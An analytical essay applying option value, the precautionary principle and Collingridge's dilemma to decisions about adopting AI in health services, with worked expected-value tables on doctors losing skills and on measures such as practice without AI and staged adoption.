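Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. Suppose officials expect logging to be worth slightly more, but aren't sure how much people will value the forest later. They can still log the forest later if they preserve it now, but they can't restore it if logging turns out to be a mistake. Preserving it is therefore worth more than a comparison of average outcomes suggests, and the difference is called its option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a ring road through public forests near Paris. Planners who replace each uncertain result with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

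The same reasoning applies to a health service that could adopt AI and let its doctors lose the skill of working without it. Suppose the service gains 10 units of benefit in the first year and knows by the end of that year whether the AI is dependable. There is an 80% chance that it is, in which case the service gains another 100 units. There is a 20% chance that the AI fails, in which case the service loses 300 units if the doctors have lost the skill and nothing if they have kept it.

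| Choice | First year | AI dependable (80%) | AI fails (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, let the skill lapse | 10 | 100 | −300 | 10 + 80 − 60 = 30 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Adopt now, keep the skill at no cost | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Waiting is worth 50 more than adopting the AI at once, because the service can then adopt it only if it works. Adopting at once is still better than never using AI, which is worth 0. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that this kind of result can hold even if people don't dislike risk. It requires only that they learn something by waiting and are free to act on it.

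The later gain of 100 does not affect the choice between adopting now and waiting, because a dependable AI brings it either way. Waiting means giving up the first-year gain of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 60. If the first-year gain were more than 60, the service should adopt the AI immediately, despite the risk to the skill. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

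The best choice is to adopt the AI and keep the skill. This is still better than waiting if keeping the skill costs less than 10, and better than letting the skill lapse if it costs less than 60. If the cost is between 10 and 60, the service should wait.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies the same economics to decisions that AI itself might make, such as committing a patient to chemotherapy. Li argues that a system designed to maximize expected value will commit too early, but that is true only if the system ignores what it could learn by waiting. In the example, waiting has a higher expected value than immediate adoption.

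### When waiting teaches too little

The example favors waiting because it assumes that a single year reveals everything. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. If the health service learned nothing in a year and then adopted the AI anyway, it would take the same risk without the first-year gain. Waiting would then be worth 20, less than adopting at once.

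Waiting can still be worthwhile even if it brings only partial knowledge. Suppose a year's delay would expose a failing AI only half the time. Waiting would then be worth 50, compared with 30 for adopting at once. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of exposing a failing AI is greater than one in six.

A year might well be long enough to measure a program's accuracy, but not its effect on a profession. Obstetrics lost much of its skill in breech birth over decades, as experienced staff retired.

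Another difficulty is that nobody can learn about AI's long-term effects unless somebody uses it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of an oil company that has to drill a well to find out whether there is any oil. They think it strengthens the case for some development but is uncommon in conservation, because biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. AI is more like the oil well, since nobody can observe how ten years of using AI affects doctors unless some doctors use it for ten years.

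Suppose a tenth of the hospitals adopt the AI now and let the skill lapse, and after a year the rest learn what they need to know from those hospitals' experience. The early hospitals contribute 3 (a tenth of 30) and the others 72 (nine tenths of 80), for a total of 75, compared with 30 if every hospital adopts it now. Each hospital would prefer to wait, but if they all waited, none would learn anything, so the health service may have to pay some of them to go first.

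Economists have also debated how far the argument extends beyond yes-or-no choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than is generally recognized, but not always. Few studies have estimated how much option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation, but much less than better estimates of the forests' ordinary value did. For AI too, measuring the gains and losses may be more useful than refining the case for waiting.

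### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle brings a similar concern into law. Under its weak form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. This form covers only cost-effective measures.

The strong form goes much further. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even if nobody has established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A health ministry following the weak form could pay for doctors to practice without AI before anyone had proved that they were losing skill. The strong form would bar hospitals from using a software company's product until the company had shown that it did not erode doctors' skill. No company could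 show this, because the evidence would have to come from hospitals that had used the product for years.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle. He objects to the strong form because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. A government that demands long trials of a new drug protects people from its side effects, but others may die before they can get it. In the same way, a hospital's doctors may lose skill if it adopts AI, and patients whom the AI would have saved may die if it refuses, so the strong form prohibits both choices.

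Sunstein suggests that people think the precautionary principle gives clear guidance because they overlook some of the risks. They dislike losing something they have more than missing out on a benefit. It would be an obvious loss if a hospital's last radiologist who reads scans without software retired, but a patient whose tumor the software would have caught may never find out.

Sunstein's other objection concerns the word "irreversible". He writes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), "All losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear." Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it doesn't call for a special principle. A permanent loss has to be large before it justifies much precaution, and precautions may cause permanent losses too. Money spent on unnecessary safeguards,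 for example, can't be recovered.

Sunstein nevertheless supports the narrower principle that governments should sometimes pay extra to stay flexible while they learn. Arrow and Fisher make much the same argument, so Sunstein and the defenders of precaution agree more than their language suggests.

Sunstein also describes a kind of irreversible loss that option value doesn't capture. Some things, such as a species or a friendship, differ in kind from money, and people who lose them don't feel that an equivalent sum would make up for it. The worked example puts every gain and loss on one scale, which is reasonable for a hospital choosing software but much less so for someone who might lose the ability to make close friends. Sunstein doesn't offer a rule for such cases, but officials should at least consider these losses separately instead of adding them to a total.

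### What defenders of precaution reply

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that it does not apply to every imaginable harm. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, cite a UNESCO version under which the harm must be morally unacceptable and "scientifically plausible". For AI, this could mean requiring an identified chain of steps from its use to the lasting loss, each of which researchers could check.

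There is an identified mechanism by which AI could erode doctors' skill. AI reduces practice, skills decline without practice, and doctors who never learned a skill can't teach it. The general fear that AI will make society soulless lacks such a mechanism. But delaying the use of AI can also cause harm through an identified mechanism, since a tumor that nobody notices goes on growing. Requiring a mechanism therefore screens out speculation, but it isn't enough to choose between two plausible harms.

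Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, doubts that enough is known about AI for the principle to apply, because experts disagree so strongly about the dangers. That may be right about the claim that AI could end civilization, but the evidence is better for some harms than for others, so it makes more sense to apply the principle to each harm separately than to AI as a whole.

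Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar put more weight on consent. They draw on an argument that people may play Russian roulette with their own heads but not with someone else's, however small the risk. An adult who confides in a chatbot mostly risks harm to themselves, but a patient in 2045 whose doctors can't work when their software fails will not have agreed to that risk. The lack of consent is a good reason to give extra protection to people who have no say in the decision. It doesn't settle the matter, because a patient who can't have the software today may not have agreed to go without it.

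Sunstein himself mentions a more practical defense, that officials tend to neglect risks that will materialize only later. This applies well to AI, since a hospital manager who stops having staff train without it saves money this year and leaves a successor to deal with the consequences.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting is less attractive if David Collingridge was right that control has become slow and expensive by the time a technology's harms are clear. In the dilemma he described in 1980, people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. In Arrow and Fisher's example, the forest stays as it is while officials learn about it. Hospitals, however, keep reorganizing around AI software while researchers gather evidence, so the software becomes harder to give up by the time people know whether they should.

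Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many scholars cite the dilemma but ignore what Collingridge proposed to do about it. He wanted decisions to be cheap to correct. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", and if nobody could estimate it, he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also preferred several small systems to one large one, even if they cost more to run. A health service that followed his advice might sign short contracts with three AI suppliers and pay more per scan than under a 20-year national contract.

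Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners expect demand to grow and build power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, so the forecast seems to have been right. Similarly, a ministry that expects AI to read every scan may train fewer radiologists, and the resulting shortage would make AI indispensable.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could influence the decision against powerful interests. This omission matters because how hard a technology is to control depends on who is trying to control it. UnitedHealth could presumably stop using nH Predict fairly easily, but its patients can't make it stop without years in court.

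### The doctors' call for a moratorium

In May 2023, a group of health professionals warned about AI and called for governments to act before there was proof. Their paper, *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues, *BMJ Global Health*, 2023), described three threats from the misuse of existing kinds of AI: manipulation and control of people, deadlier weapons, and the replacement of human labor. It also warned about a future AI that could improve itself and perform the full range of human tasks.

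BMJ Group announced the article as a call to halt AI research until governments had regulated it. But according to *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* in Becker's Hospital Review, the proposed moratorium covered "self-improving artificial general intelligence", which was theoretical at the time. The moratorium would not have stopped hospitals from using software to read scans, or people from confiding in chatbots.

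Option value gives this proposal some support, because people who hold off on building a machine can still build it later, but they might have no way to undo building one they couldn't control. McCoy and colleagues also warned that the "window of opportunity" to avoid serious harm was closing, which is Collingridge's point about acting early.

However, a moratorium is useful only if people use the time. McCoy and colleagues wanted it to last until proper regulation was in place, but a legislature can pass a law without anyone having learned how to keep such a machine under control. A better condition would be a safety test that developers had to pass. The moratorium would also have to be international, as they recognized. A health service can preserve its doctors' skill whatever its neighbors do, but a country that stops building dangerous AI is still exposed to what others build.

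### Measures that keep options open

Practice without AI is the most direct way to keep a skill. Suppose the doctors in the worked example went without AI one day in five, the rule that Park and colleagues simulated, and the health service lost a fifth of its first-year gain as a result. That loss would be 2, and adopting the AI would be worth 88, compared with 80 for waiting.

That assumes one day of practice a week preserves the skill completely, which it did not do in the simulation. If practice only halved the loss from a failure, adopting the AI with practice would be worth 58, which is much better than letting the skill lapse but worse than waiting. So a health service should find out how well practice works before relying on it.

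Doctors could practise working without AI at little risk to patients. The AI could run in the background, and a colleague could compare its answer with the doctor's before the patient went home. The hospital would also have a record of how well its doctors worked unaided.

A hospital also needs a fallback procedure for outages, and can test it as a benefits office could, by switching the software off. A ward that did this for a day every few months, with extra staff on hand, might discover that only two nurses remember how to order a blood test by phone, while there is still time for them to teach the others. The test would slow some care and require some overtime, but even a modest chance of a long outage would justify it.

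Staged adoption limits the damage a mistake can do. If some hospitals continue without AI for several years, researchers can compare them with the others, and the health service still has people who could retrain everyone else. If the AI turns out to help, patients in the slower hospitals miss out on its benefits in the meantime, so the service should speed up adoption when the results are good.

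The first hospitals to adopt AI need a right to withdraw that they can use in practice. They must be able to afford to end the contract, be able to get their data back, and still have staff who can do the work without AI. An end date would also help, because the arrangement would then continue only if someone decided to renew it.

Critics of the precautionary principle would rather regulate particular uses. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from AEI, an American think tank that favors free markets, calls the European Union's AI Act an example of the precautionary approach. Under the act, high-risk systems must pass strict tests before sale, and their operators must monitor them afterwards and shut them down if they do significant unexpected harm. AEI argues that such general frameworks, designed for an earlier kind of AI, suit language models poorly, and that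 rules for specific applications would probably work better.

Rules for specific uses suit many harms. A regulator could require evidence from several hospitals that a sepsis alarm works, without requiring the same of appointment-scheduling software. Such rules place little burden on harmless uses of AI, and the regulator needs evidence only about the product in question.

Assessing AI systems one at a time can miss harm that builds up across many products. Social Europe's *AI's real danger is what it does well* criticizes the AI Act for this approach. A hospital might use dozens of programs that are each safe and still end up with staff who can't run it without them. The article proposes an index of what people can still do without AI and a limit on which tasks AI may take over. A regulator could publish such an index alongside its product rules. If the index fell for several years, the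 regulator could require people to practice more without AI, even if no one had proved which program was responsible.

### How likely the harm has to be

Nobody knows that an AI has exactly a 20% chance of failing. Sunstein warns in *Knightian Uncertainty* that eliminating the worst possible outcome at any price can impose high costs or sacrifice very large benefits. People may be tempted to do this when they can't estimate a probability, but a health service could instead work out how high the chance of failure would have to be for each measure to be worth its cost.

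For the worked example, the table gives the chance of failure above which each measure is better than adopting the AI everywhere and letting the skill lapse.

| Measure | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Adopt with practice that fully preserves the skill, at a cost of 2 | 0.7% |
| Wait one year | 3.3% |
| Adopt in a tenth of hospitals for the first year | 3.3% |
| Wait five years, at a cost of 10 a year | 16.7% |
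| Ban the AI permanently | 27.5% |

These percentages depend on invented numbers, but their order is informative. Practice sacrifices little, so it is worthwhile even if failure is very unlikely, and people who disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 40% can agree on it. A permanent ban is worthwhile only if failure is much more likely, because it also gives up the gain of 100 if the AI is dependable. If the loss from a failure were 3,000 instead of 300, waiting five years would be worthwhile above a 1.7% risk and a permanent ban above 3.5%.

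Even then, a ban would be the wrong choice if practice fully preserved the skill, because adopting the AI while continuing to practice is worth more than never using it, however likely failure is. The case for a ban is therefore strongest where people can't preserve their ability to go back to doing without the technology while they use it.

The case for acting before there is proof is clearest for armed machines that replace soldiers. A government might promise to withdraw them after a trial period, but it could then break that promise without soldiers' cooperation. Citizens might learn that the trial had gone badly and be unable to do anything about it. A ban on these weapons would also not affect AI's medical benefits.

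Companion chatbots for young children are a harder case. No study has shown that they do lasting harm, but one that followed children until they grew up would produce its results too late for those children. A limit on daily use would preserve time for friends and have fairly small drawbacks. A temporary ban would have larger ones, especially for children who have nobody else to talk to, so it would need stronger evidence of harm. Lawmakers could lift the ban later, but while it lasted they would have to collect evidence from places without one to learn more about whether the chatbots do harm.
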